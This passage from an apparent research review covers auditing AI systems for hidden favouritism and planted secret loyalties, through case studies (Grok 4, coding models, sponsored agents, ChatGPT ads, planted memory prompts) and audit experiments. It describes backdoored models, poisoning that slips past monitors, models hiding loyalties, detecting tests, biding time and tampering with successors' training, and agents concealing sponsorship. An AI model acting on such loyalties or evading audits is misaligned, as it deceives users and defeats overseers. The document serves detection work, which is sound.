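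The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or to tend to err in the same direction. Recommendations can break this condition, because an answer that names one supplier may leave out another. A stricter version holds however the tests are related, but it divides q by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/m. For 25 candidates that is about 3.8, which makes the limit for a lone suspect stricter than Bonferroni's. A "false" discovery here means only a gain due to chance, so a brand that a model favours because its name is familiar counts as a true discovery, even though nobody did anything wrong.

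### What provider logs would add

An outside auditor has to invent the questions it asks an AI system, so the answers may not represent what real users see. The company that runs the system has logs of real conversations, which would show how often people ask about each supplier and what the assistant tells them. The logs could also include the instructions stored in the assistant's memory. If the company recorded what users did next, its logs might show whether a recommendation led to a sale.

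Logs would also reduce the risk that a model behaves differently because it detects a test. Finke and Casper found at least 23 replies in which Claude models suggested they might be in a test. A popular service could collect 4.8 million relevant answers without any extra questions, but some loyalties would still activate too rarely to show up in an overall count.

However, logs don't replace controlled experiments, because users who mention a supplier may already prefer it, and people with different needs ask different questions. An auditor could look for suspicious patterns in the logs, then swap names in similar prompts to see whether the names caused them.

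Sharing conversations with an auditor can expose medical questions, legal problems and business secrets. Removing names doesn't reliably hide who wrote them, because the details can identify a person. The provider could instead run the auditor's analysis itself and release only totals. If the provider or one of its employees were under suspicion, the auditor would need a way to check those totals, perhaps by sending test questions from ordinary accounts and confirming that they appeared correctly in the logs.

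Totals can still reveal something about individuals, especially when an auditor asks for many of them. *Differential privacy* limits this by adding random noise, so that including or leaving out any one person's data hardly changes the probability of any published result. For the supplier that received 1,200 recommendations in 10,000 answers instead of the expected 1,000, chance would typically move the count by about 30. If each person contributed one answer, noise with a standard deviation of 14 would ensure that no individual changed the probability of any result by more than about 11%. The combined uncertainty would rise only from 30 to about 33, so the abnormal gain would still be obvious. But if the favouritism affected only 20 conversations, the same noise could easily hide it, and the auditor could not read those conversations to find out what they had in common.

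## Whom do deployed AI systems favour?

Researchers who audit deployed AI systems usually start with a suspected beneficiary. They have found plenty of favouritism this way, but they have seldom identified the cause except where there was a written instruction.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4. Within days, users noticed that the chatbot looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested political subjects. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of its 64 citations (84%) referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch got similar results on several other subjects.

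Grok displays some of its reasoning, so nobody had to infer from a pattern in its answers that it considers Elon Musk's views. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes one line: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

This was a very simple audit, with one name on the candidate list, a count from a single question, and no formal baseline. It hardly needed a baseline, since an even-handed search about a Middle Eastern conflict would not return one American businessman's opinions five times out of six. But the count doesn't show how much those opinions changed Grok's answers. To measure that, an auditor would have to compare Grok's answers with and without the search.

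xAI's explanation, which appears in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), was that the model had drawn an unwanted conclusion about its own identity. When a user asked what it thought, it inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk, and went looking for Musk's posts. By 15 July, xAI had changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.

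This explanation is plausible, and outsiders could have tested part of it. If it is right, Grok should have searched for Musk much less often when users asked for the arguments on each side instead of its own opinion. But a model that xAI had deliberately trained to defer to Musk might behave the same way. The new system prompt doesn't show which explanation is right, because an instruction can suppress a behaviour whatever its cause. In Finke and Casper's later tests, xAI's models were also the most lenient towards their own developer, which is consistent with both explanations.

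Musk obviously gained and, as the company's owner, had about as strong a link to the model as anyone could have. But the public evidence can't show whether anybody intended the favouritism.

### Google, Amazon and Microsoft in generated code

Zhang and colleagues audited coding models using a much longer candidate list. They chose 30 kinds of programming task, such as cloud hosting and speech recognition, and listed services from at least five providers for each. Seven models then wrote code from scratch, answering each request 20 times, for a total of about 20,000 responses. The median Gini index was 0.80, meaning that the models mostly used services from a few providers.

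Some of this favouritism has no apparent motive. DeepSeek is a Chinese company with no evident reason to promote Google, yet DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of its responses on speech recognition.

There is more reason to suspect Google's own model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, of favouring Google's services. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered services for 15 of the 30 tasks, and Gemini preferred Google's in 8 of those. Most of the other models preferred Amazon's services more often than Google's. The exception was Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta would gain nothing obvious by sending customers to Google, so a model may be able to acquire this preference by accident, though Zhang and colleagues found it particularly strong in Gemini.

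Limiting the comparison to those 15 tasks mattered because Google would have led the overall totals even if the models had chosen at random. It had services for 28 of the 30 tasks, compared with 20 for Amazon and 18 for Microsoft.

The researchers also examined cases where a model replaced a service in the user's existing code. Google supplied the replacement in 14.9% of these cases and Amazon in 2.1%, while Microsoft's services were replaced most often. Most replacements occurred when the models were fixing bugs or translating code into another language, which often involves rewriting much of the program. When the models only added tests or new functions, they replaced the service 0.3% of the time. This looks more like a side effect of rewriting than an effort to win customers for Google. The effect on users could be the same, though, since 87% of the participants in a separate test didn't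 notice that the service had changed.

Market share doesn't explain the results, since Microsoft's share of the hosting code was tiny. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained Gemini on good examples of code for its own services, "inadvertently or intentionally", but they had no access to the training data. All seven models are about two years old or more, so the results may not hold for current models.

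### Experiments with sponsors

Wu and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about causes by creating the conflict of interest themselves. They told 23 models, acting as flight-booking agents, that the company earned a commission from certain airlines and would like the agent to give those airlines priority. This was a suggestion that the models were free to ignore. Each model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

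The candidate list was the sponsoring airlines, which the researchers drew at random for each trial so that a famous name could not explain the result. The baseline rate of sponsored recommendations is close to zero, because an agent that served only the traveller would always choose the cheaper, unsponsored flight. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 70% for Qwen-3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

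Recommendations differed greatly between users, which the averages don't show. The models recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of users whose messages suggested a well-paid occupation and to 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 62 percentage points. An auditor who tested only one type of user could therefore badly misjudge the size of the favouritism. Users would also have had trouble noticing it, because GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus, which recommended sponsors comparatively rarely, failed to disclose it 98% of the time.

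*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with twelve models and found that the preference for sponsors disappeared in all of them when the user asked for a comparison table, a request of about 30 tokens. The request did not solve the problem when the sponsored product was harmful, such as a predatory loan. An auditor who always asks for a table might therefore clear a system that steers users who don't ask for one.

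A model can favour an advertiser without being instructed to. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. The models chose a particular drug in 35% of responses without an advert and in 47.6% with a clearly labelled advert for it. The rate without an advert is an unusually good baseline because the drug's merits were the same in both conditions. The models may have treated the advert as medical evidence or simply been more likely to name a drug they had just read about, and neither explanation would require a bias towards the manufacturer.

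Labels may also influence AI agents that shop on a user's behalf. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested this by showing agents a mock shopping page with eight products. For each type of product, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and gave some products labels such as "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or "Only 3 Remaining".

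Labels are assigned at random, so the difference between the purchase rates with and without a label is the label's effect. In a hypothetical case, the agent chooses among eight products and buys the one labelled "Overall Pick" 20% of the time. The other seven share the remaining 80%, or about 11% each, so the label raises a product's purchase rate by about 9 percentage points. In practice, the marketplace decides which products get such labels, and could sell them or give them to its own products. An auditor who found that an agent favoured a marketplace's own brand would therefore need to examine the page as well as the model, since the agent's developer might not have caused the preference.

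### Advertising in ChatGPT

These experiments show how models respond to sponsors, but not whether any company lets payment change its chatbot's answers. ChatGPT is the obvious place to look, because OpenAI (2026) began testing adverts there on 9 February 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that by October more than 100,000 advertisers were using the system and the adverts were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

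OpenAI promises that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers, which "remain independent and unbiased". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply while another reads the conversation and selects adverts, so the conversation influences the adverts by design. The drug experiment shows why the separation matters. If an advert's text reached the model that writes the answers, it could affect them without anyone planning it.

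Lurie and colleagues used 91 simulated accounts to collect 3,602 adverts from 191 advertisers in more than 127,000 ChatGPT conversations, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Their main result was that accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods saw more adverts. They also found that the adverts were clearly separate from the answers, but this separation can't show whether an advertiser also gets better treatment in the answer above its advert.

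SE Ranking, a search-marketing company, came closer to testing that. Deda (2026), *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, describes the company's study of 50,006 commercial prompts from the United States. About 26% of them produced an advert, and the answer named the advertiser in only 4.44% of those cases, according to Search Engine Land's *Study: ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts*.

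Even if payment had caused all those mentions, it would have added the advertiser's name to only about 1.2% of the answers (0.26 × 0.0444). That is fairly reassuring, but it covers only one way an advertiser could gain. ChatGPT could also leave out the advertiser's rivals, describe them less favourably, or recommend the advertiser in conversations where its advert didn't appear. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that answers cited the advertiser 3.63% of the time in ChatGPT and 11.53% in Google's AI Mode. Even at the higher rate, this overlap doesn't prove favouritism, because prominent companies tend both to advertise and to deserve a mention.

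A better test would treat the start of an advertising campaign like the announcement in an event study. The auditor would measure how often ChatGPT recommended a company before and after it began to advertise, and subtract the change for similar companies that didn't. Suppose ChatGPT recommends the advertiser in 8% of answers before the campaign and 12% after, while the rate for the similar companies rises from 8% to 9%. The estimated effect is 3 percentage points. With 1,000 independent answers for each of the four figures, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so chance could plausibly explain the result. With 5,000 answers for each, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points, which makes chance a poor explanation.

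The number of advertisers grew fivefold between late August and October, so auditors have many starting dates to study. Public collections such as the ChatGPT Ads Library, which *CHO-Bench* (2026) cites, could help them work out who was advertising and when. However, companies often start advertising when they launch a product, and the launch itself can bring them legitimate attention. An auditor could avoid this problem by recruiting advertisers who agreed to switch their campaigns on and off on random days. This would detect favouritism that followed the campaign from day to day, but would miss lasting favouritism towards regular advertisers.

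Any such test would need many answers from the version of ChatGPT that consumers use. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to several systems, three times each. When they repeated a question to ChatGPT, on average only 18% of the products named in either answer appeared in both. This figure is slightly too low, because the researchers counted different names for the same product separately. Even so, the answers vary so much that a pair of screenshots from before and after a campaign would prove nothing.

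The researchers also compared the consumer website with the *API*, the connection for software developers, which many researchers prefer because it is easier to automate. The two versions of ChatGPT shared only 12% of the websites they cited. Two answers from the consumer version shared 26%, so randomness accounts for much of the difference but probably not all of it. The researchers couldn't confirm that both versions ran the same model. An auditor who used only the API might also be testing a product without adverts. Comparing the free and paid versions of ChatGPT has a similar weakness, since a company can give paying users better answers as well as fewer adverts. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) treats answer quality and advertising as parts of the same business decision.

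So outsiders can look for signs that payment changes the answers, but they can't yet rule it out. Regulators may soon be better able to do so. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, this subjects ChatGPT to independent audits and to rules on researchers' access to data. If auditors could see which adverts and instructions reached the model before each answer, they wouldn't have to infer the effect of payment from the answers alone.

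### Recommendations planted by outsiders

The hidden prompts that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons are much easier to trace. Some include the instruction "recommend [Company] first", with the company's real name filled in. This gives investigators a candidate beneficiary, and they don't need a baseline to recognise the attempt at manipulation. They also don't need access to the model, because the instruction is in the link.

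The 31 companies came from 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services, according to PYMNTS's *How Hidden Prompts Are Influencing Enterprise AI Systems*. Bad advice in these fields could do considerable harm. Microsoft also found free tools for creating the buttons. A company could add one to its website without understanding how AI memory works, and its managers might not know if a marketing contractor had added it.

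An auditor could measure how much a company gains from a planted instruction by giving the instruction to one copy of an assistant but not to another, then asking both the same purchasing questions. The company's abnormal gain would be the difference in how often the two copies recommended it. This is easier than most audits of favouritism because the auditor can compare the system with a copy that lacks the instruction.

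### Favouritism without proof of intent

These audits show that AI systems can favour identifiable parties by margins far too large to be chance. They reveal the cause only when the researchers have evidence besides the count. Wu and colleagues wrote the sponsorship instruction themselves, and Microsoft could read the planted prompts. For Grok 4, the public has the model's displayed reasoning and xAI's statement that nobody intended the behaviour. For Gemini's preference for Google's services, the public has only the count of 8 tasks out of 15, which would be the same whether Google had arranged the preference or never noticed it.

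## Does a list of suspects help auditors find a planted loyalty?

Researchers test whether an audit can detect a planted loyalty by trying it on model organisms. In the most direct test so far, auditors questioning the models found no sign of the loyalty until they knew whom the models were loyal to, and even then most of their questions failed to reveal it. Auditors therefore have a reason to work through a list of likely principals, but they may need many questions for each name.

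### Why principals can be listed

An ordinary backdoor can respond to almost any trigger, such as a random string or a pattern in an image, so nobody could list them all. Kwon argues in *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* that loyalties are different because somebody has to want the model to serve a particular party. Kwon's candidates are nation-states, major corporations, powerful individuals, terrorist organisations and AI developers. That list is long but finite, so an auditor who can't check for every possible hidden behaviour can still check whether a model favours a particular government.

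Each check takes a lot of resources, so Kwon suggests preparing thorough tests for the most worrying candidates first. Auditors could also run general checks for odd behaviour and use the name-by-name tests only on models that fail those checks.

The argument is weaker for a loyalty that only a password activates. An auditor who tests the right name will probably see nothing without the password, and there are as many possible passwords as backdoor triggers.

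Banerjee estimates that the list would have about 25 high-priority principals: senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, senior officials in the US and allied governments, and the leaders of AI companies. The estimate grows by perhaps 500 to 2,000 low-priority names if the list includes every technical insider who can reach a leading developer's training systems.

These are rough guesses. Twenty-five seems too few if every senior official is a separate entry, but plausible if one entry covers a government's whole leadership. The estimate also leaves out ordinary companies, such as the cloud supplier in the first example. That makes sense for Banerjee, who mainly worries about a small group seizing power, but someone auditing a purchasing assistant would have to add every supplier it might recommend.

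### Building the list from motive, access and resources

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, profile the parties that might tamper with a model. Their profiles could be the starting point for a list:

| Possible attacker | Motive | Access | Resources | Risk if caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-state | Geopolitical advantage, intelligence, sabotage | Hacking, recruited insiders, suppliers | Very large | Diplomatic costs, sanctions |
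| Company insider | Ideology, foreign recruitment, personal grievance | Direct access to training systems and data | One person's access and expertise | Prosecution |
| Terrorist group | Political or military advantage | Public data that developers may collect | Small budget, limited skill | Military retaliation, prosecution |

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. Terrorist groups might well try, but would have less chance of succeeding. They also include misaligned AI systems, which might tamper with their successors' training but might not serve any party that an auditor could name.

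The paper leaves criminals off its list of suspects because ransomware and data theft pay better. It does describe how someone could make money from a planted loyalty, by biasing the models that hedge funds consult in favour of a security and buying it before the models' recommendations push up the price. An investigator who suspected this would probably learn more from the trading records than from the models' answers.

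The table lists attackers, but an auditor needs to test for loyalty to principals, and the two can differ. An engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service would plant a loyalty to that service's government. If the auditor tested only for loyalty to the engineer, the model would pass.

Access is particularly useful for ranking the candidates. Outsiders can put material on public websites, but they can't control whether it survives a developer's filters or has the effect they want. Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether this could produce a sophisticated loyalty. Tampering with the later stages of training allows more control but usually requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. An auditor looking for a sophisticated loyalty should therefore rank people with inside access, and governments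 able to recruit them, above groups with only a strong motive.

It also matters who draws up the list. Policy Gradients, a publication on AI policy, points out that the US institutions currently in a position to evaluate advanced models all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to test for loyalty to a developer or a foreign state, but little reason to test for loyalty to the executive branch. An auditor outside the government would be more likely to include the executive branch on the list.

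### What auditors found with and without the name

Lamerton and Roger tested how much it helps auditors to know the principal. They planted the same loyalty to a politician in open Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In conversations that met the activation condition, the models encouraged extreme acts on the politician's behalf about 70% of the time. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations that didn't meet it, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

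The researchers then audited the models with five levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the auditor knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties |
| 3 | As level 2, plus this loyalty's activation condition |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal's name |
| 5 | Both the name and the activation condition |

At each level they used five simple methods: asking the model about its loyalty, writing the beginning of its reply, writing the beginning of a supposedly private scratchpad, having it continue a text outside the chat format, and letting it write the user's messages as well as its own. Each method had ten prompts, and they collected three completions for each prompt, or 30 for every combination of model, method and level.

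Without the name, the auditors found nothing in 1,350 completions from the three models, even when they knew the activation condition. With the name but not the activation condition, they had some success:

| Method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Starting the reply | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Starting the scratchpad | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Continuing a text | 3% | 0% | 13% |
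| Writing the user's messages | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| All methods together | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |

This is the best evidence that a list of principals would help, because the name helped the auditors more than the activation condition did. But the individual percentages are very uncertain. The highest, 17%, is 5 answers out of 30, which could have come from as few as two of the ten prompts.

Real auditors would also have more trouble recognising a success. An AI judge flagged 106 answers across all the models and levels, and the researchers accepted 71 of them (67%) after checking by hand. The researchers had chosen the activation condition themselves, so they could reject a confession that gave the wrong one. An auditor who knew only the name couldn't do that. The untrained versions of the models produced no confirmed hits at any level, but that result depends on the same manual checking.

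Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. They ran 20 conversations for each model and level. Petri's scores didn't reliably separate the loyal models from untrained ones unless it was given both the name and the activation condition. With both, it brought out the loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest and largest models and 50% with the middle one.

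But the untrained models also gave answers that looked loyal. The smallest did so in 70% of conversations, more often than the version with the planted loyalty. Petri was playing angry supporters willing to take extreme action, and a model with weak safeguards may encourage such people no matter which politician they support. A high rate for a suspected politician is therefore weak evidence of a planted loyalty until the auditor knows the rate for other politicians.

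### Comparing the suspect with similar names

According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a comprehensive audit would test a model in situations where each priority principal's interests are at stake, and compare the results with matched controls. Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, giving the auditor full knowledge. The simple methods produced hits in 18% of 50 answers about the true principal, compared with 4% to 8% for each of the four other politicians.

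The true principal ranked first, but 50 answers per name is too few to be sure. The difference between 18% and 8% is only five answers, nine versus four, which chance could plausibly explain. An auditor would need about 140 independent answers per name to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the 5% level.

Petri also scored the true principal higher than the other politicians on three of its four measures when it was given full information. When it was given the name but not the activation condition, the scores did not differ meaningfully. An auditor with a list of names may therefore also need a list of possible activation conditions, and would have to test every combination of name and condition.

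Lamerton and Roger say that this search is computationally prohibitive for even a moderately broad list. That seems too pessimistic for Banerjee's 25 names. With 40 possible activation conditions and 20 conversations for each combination of name and condition, the auditor would need 20,000 conversations. At $1 each, they would cost $20,000, a small sum for a company that sells a widely used model. Lamerton and Roger are more clearly right about the longer list, because 2,000 names would require 1.6 million conversations. They suggest ranking the names by threat and using similarities between activation conditions to reduce the number of tests.

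The result of an audit also depends on which politicians serve as controls. A less selective version of the 7-billion-parameter model also encouraged extreme acts on behalf of other politicians in 19% of conversations, or perhaps 13% after allowing for the judge's errors. These were mostly politicians who resembled the principal. The judge counted loyal behaviour in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them, but in none of 11 about another. An auditor who used only the first as a control would have seen a much smaller difference from the true principal. Using several controls, some similar to the suspect and some not, would show whether the model favours one person or a whole political group.

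### The cost of testing every name

Suppose that each question about the right name has a probability h of producing a hit. The chance of at least one hit in n independent questions is

1 − (1 − h)^n

Asking directly produced hits in at least 10% of the answers from each of the three models. At a 10% rate, 30 questions give a 96% chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.9³⁰). At 30 questions per name, testing 25 names would take 750 questions, and testing 2,000 would take 60,000.

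At a hit rate of 3%, 30 questions per name give a 60% chance of at least one hit. The auditor would need 104 questions per name to get back to 96%, for a total of 2,600 questions for the short list and 208,000 for the long one.

The lower rate is realistic. Lamerton and Roger made three more versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, with a smaller share of loyalty examples in the training data. The loyalty still activated in 56% to 65% of suitable conversations. Yet when the auditors knew the name but not the activation condition, no method produced more than one hit in 30 answers, and most produced none. Asking more questions won't help if a method never works on a particular model.

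The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. Lamerton and Roger's 30 answers came from ten prompts. If the three answers to each prompt always agreed, the auditor would in effect have only ten trials, and at a hit rate of 10% the chance of success would fall from 96% to 65%.

False hits are a bigger problem. If the auditor flags any name that produces a single hit in 30 questions, even a low rate of false hits can swamp the real one:

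| False hits per answer | Innocent names flagged out of 24 | Innocent names flagged out of 1,999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1 | about 60 |
| 1% | about 6 | about 520 |
| 6% | about 20 | about 1,690 |

The 6% figure is in the middle of the range for the four matched controls, although the auditor in that test also knew the activation condition. If false hits are nearly that common, a single hit is very weak evidence. The auditor would have to compare hit rates across names, which takes more questions, and allow for the number of names tested.

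Ranking the list saves a lot of work. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the principal is among the top 25 names and a 30% chance that it is among the next 2,000. Each question about the true principal has a 3% chance of revealing the loyalty, and the auditor has already asked 30 questions about each of the top 25 without success. Asking 74 more about each would take 1,850 questions and raise the overall chance of finding the principal by more than 20 percentage points. Spending those 1,850 questions on the longer list, at 30 per name, would cover only about 62 new names and raise the chance by about half a point. The auditor should therefore test the most likely names thoroughly before moving on.

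### Finding the name another way

An auditor who can see the training data may not need a list of suspects. Lamerton and Roger randomly sampled 100 conversations from the training data of each of the three additional models. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, without mentioning loyalties or politicians.

| Share of the data that taught the loyalty | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, conversations that taught the loyalty |
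|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Samples of this size should contain about 12, 6 and 3 conversations that taught the loyalty, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. But an investigator may need only one, because a conversation that urges violence on behalf of a politician reveals both the principal and the kind of user who triggers the loyalty. Finding one could replace a search through hundreds of names.

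These numbers are tiny, and outside auditors can seldom see a developer's training data. The harmful examples can also be harder to spot. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack, Phantom Transfer, in which a monitor that was told exactly how the attack worked still failed to remove them. So far, as Kwon points out, this attack has made models favor a country, which is very different from a strategic loyalty.

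An auditor may also learn the name from the model itself. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave their auditors no list and no hints. They built 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One of the behaviours is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, also Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which gave the model many varied texts to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest models to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools.

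These averages are a poor guide to the four models that favoured Russia, because success varied widely between behaviours. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. Ten guesses is also generous for identifying a principal, because ten names picked at random from a list of 25 would include the right one 40% of the time.

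Another of the behaviours resembles a loyalty, in that some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. It did much better with a tool that had the model write users' messages, because the invented users claimed to work for Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Lamerton and Roger tried a simpler version of this method and found nothing without the name, so it doesn't work on every model.

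One of the main difficulties Sheshadri and colleagues found was that their investigator often saw relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. A list of principals might help by supplying hypotheses to test, but it could also be a distraction. When the investigator had access to summaries of Petri's conversations, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. In the runs where it read them, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. An auditor with 25 names might similarly stop looking for anyone else.

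Neither experiment shows how much a list would help, because Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors the right name and Sheshadri and colleagues gave theirs no names. A better test would give some auditors a list of 25 names, only one of them correct, and compare their results with those of auditors who had no list.

Both experiments mostly looked for confessions or openly suspicious behaviour. Who-benefits analysis would look for unequal treatment instead, and one small audit has tried this. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes an entry in a hackathon that Apart Research held in July 2026. The entrant audited a 7-billion-parameter model with a planted loyalty. When asked directly, the model denied having any hidden loyalty. The entrant then gave it business and legal scenarios that differed only in the company's name. The model recommended strict regulatory scrutiny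 for the control company, but made excuses for the target company's market dominance and suggested ways to protect its reputation.

This suggests that swapping names can reveal a loyalty that direct questions miss. But it was one person's weekend project on one model, and the write-up gives no effect sizes and no results for an untrained copy, which might have favoured the same company just because the company's name was familiar.

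## When does a list of beneficiaries miss the hidden one?

Swapping names can reveal favouritism only towards the names an auditor tries. Even a complete list won't help if the principal gains too little, too rarely or too late for anyone to measure. These problems can arise even if the attacker has never heard of who-benefits analysis.

### The principal is not on the list

Suppose a mining investor pays an engineer at an AI company to make the company's model favour the investor's business whenever officials ask about drilling permits. Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists 25 high-priority principals, but they are government officials and leaders of AI companies, so the investor isn't among them. The longer list might include the engineer but not the investor.

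A clean result is weaker evidence than it may appear. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a secret loyalty, a 60% chance that the list includes its principal, and an 80% chance that the tests catch a principal who is on the list. If the model passes, the chance that it has a secret loyalty falls only to about 5.5%. Perfect tests would reduce it to 4.3%. Extending the list instead, so that it has a 90% chance of including the principal, would reduce it to 3.0%. An auditor with good tests may therefore gain more from adding names than from improving the tests.

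### The benefit is spread across a group

A model might favour a whole country's exporters instead of one company. Suppose buyers ask it to choose among 100 equally good suppliers, half of them from that country. If the model raises the country's share from 50% to 55%, the average share of its suppliers rises from 1% to 1.1%. An auditor testing all 100 suppliers separately would need about 170,000 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase that small in any particular supplier's share. Testing the country as a single candidate would take about 620 answers.

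Choosing which group to check is difficult because the same suppliers can be grouped by country, industry, owner, size or political connections, and each grouping adds tests. Asking a model about a country's government might reveal nothing, because the model can favour that country's exporters without praising its leaders.

Ideological favouritism should be easier to notice. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying kind of planted behaviour because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about politically sensitive subjects. But they acknowledge that people disagree about which answers are neutral. Without an agreed baseline, an auditor can show that a model leans in some direction but not how much anyone has gained.

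One way around this is to compare the model's usual answers with those it gives while impersonating each side. When Arcuschin and colleagues adapted an earlier study that used this method, impersonating a Republican shifted the model's agreement rates 1.6 to 3 times as much as impersonating a Democrat. This suggests that its usual answers were closer to the Democratic ones, though the model may simply have exaggerated Republican views more. Even if the lean is real, it doesn't show that the Democratic Party or anyone else arranged it.

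### Somebody loses and nobody visibly gains

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a small model to give negative responses about Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him. Musk's competitors and critics might all benefit slightly, but none would stand out in a list of gains.

An auditor can handle this case by looking for unusual losses as well as gains. For one candidate in evenly matched contests, testing in both directions raises the number of trials needed from about 620 to about 780. The victim would still have to be on the list, and the auditor would still need to work out who wanted to harm them.

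Sometimes the outputs don't name a victim either. Banerjee and Aarne describe an imagined attack in which Chinese intelligence corrupts an American coding model. The model adds exploitable bugs only when it recognises signs of an American software environment, such as the naming style of a federal contractor. It adds so few that the total stays within the normal range for AI-written code. Counting which companies the model recommends would not reveal this attack. An auditor would have to give the model similar programming tasks with American and foreign details and compare the security of the code.

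Cruder sabotage is easier to find. If an attacker makes a model generally less capable, ordinary performance tests should show the decline without anyone having to identify a beneficiary.

### The payoff comes later

Suppose an assistant helps officials write a technical standard and suggests a clause that only one company's products will meet five years from now. The company has gained nothing yet, so an auditor checking contracts or revenue would find nothing abnormal. The auditor could still count how often the assistant suggests such clauses, but would need to foresee whom they might help.

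A model that waits for one decisive opportunity is harder to catch because it may not produce any outputs that favour its hidden beneficiary beforehand. Banerjee expects this to be the best strategy for a secretly loyal AI, which would behave well for a long time and act when it had enough influence. It could pass its loyalty to its successors by tampering with their training. Years of ordinary answers would not distinguish such a model from an honest one.

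An auditor could create an opportunity for a model to act on a hidden loyalty. In *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, Kwon suggests giving an artificially loyal model access to a simulated training pipeline and watching what it tries to do. Kwon argues that a loyal model can benefit its principal in countless ways, but can pass on its loyalty only by interfering with the development of other models. Auditors therefore have far fewer actions to watch for. The approach doesn't cover a model that is already powerful enough to act without a successor, and a capable model might recognise the simulation.

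Kwon also suggests examining possible actions that the model didn't take. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so an auditor who can see these probabilities could check whether actions that help a particular party are unusually close to being chosen. Kwon calls such methods "somewhat aspirational".

### The loyalty rarely activates

Averages hide a loyalty that affects only a few conversations. Suppose a model chooses the principal's product in 55% of evenly matched contests instead of 50%, but only in 1% of prompts. Its average preference is

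0.01 × 5 percentage points = 0.05 percentage points

The number of trials needed is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of the difference. Making the difference 100 times smaller therefore multiplies the requirement by 100², or 10,000. With a list of 25 candidates, the requirement for each rises from about 1,380 trials to 13.8 million:

| Prompts in which the loyalty activates | Average preference | Trials per candidate |
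|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 points | 1,380 |
| 10% | 0.5 points | 138,000 |
| 1% | 0.05 points | 13.8 million |
| 0.1% | 0.005 points | 1.4 billion |

At the price Zhang and colleagues paid for their coding audit, 13.8 million answers would cost about $110,000. Testing all 25 candidates would cost about $2.8 million, which a government or a large developer could afford.

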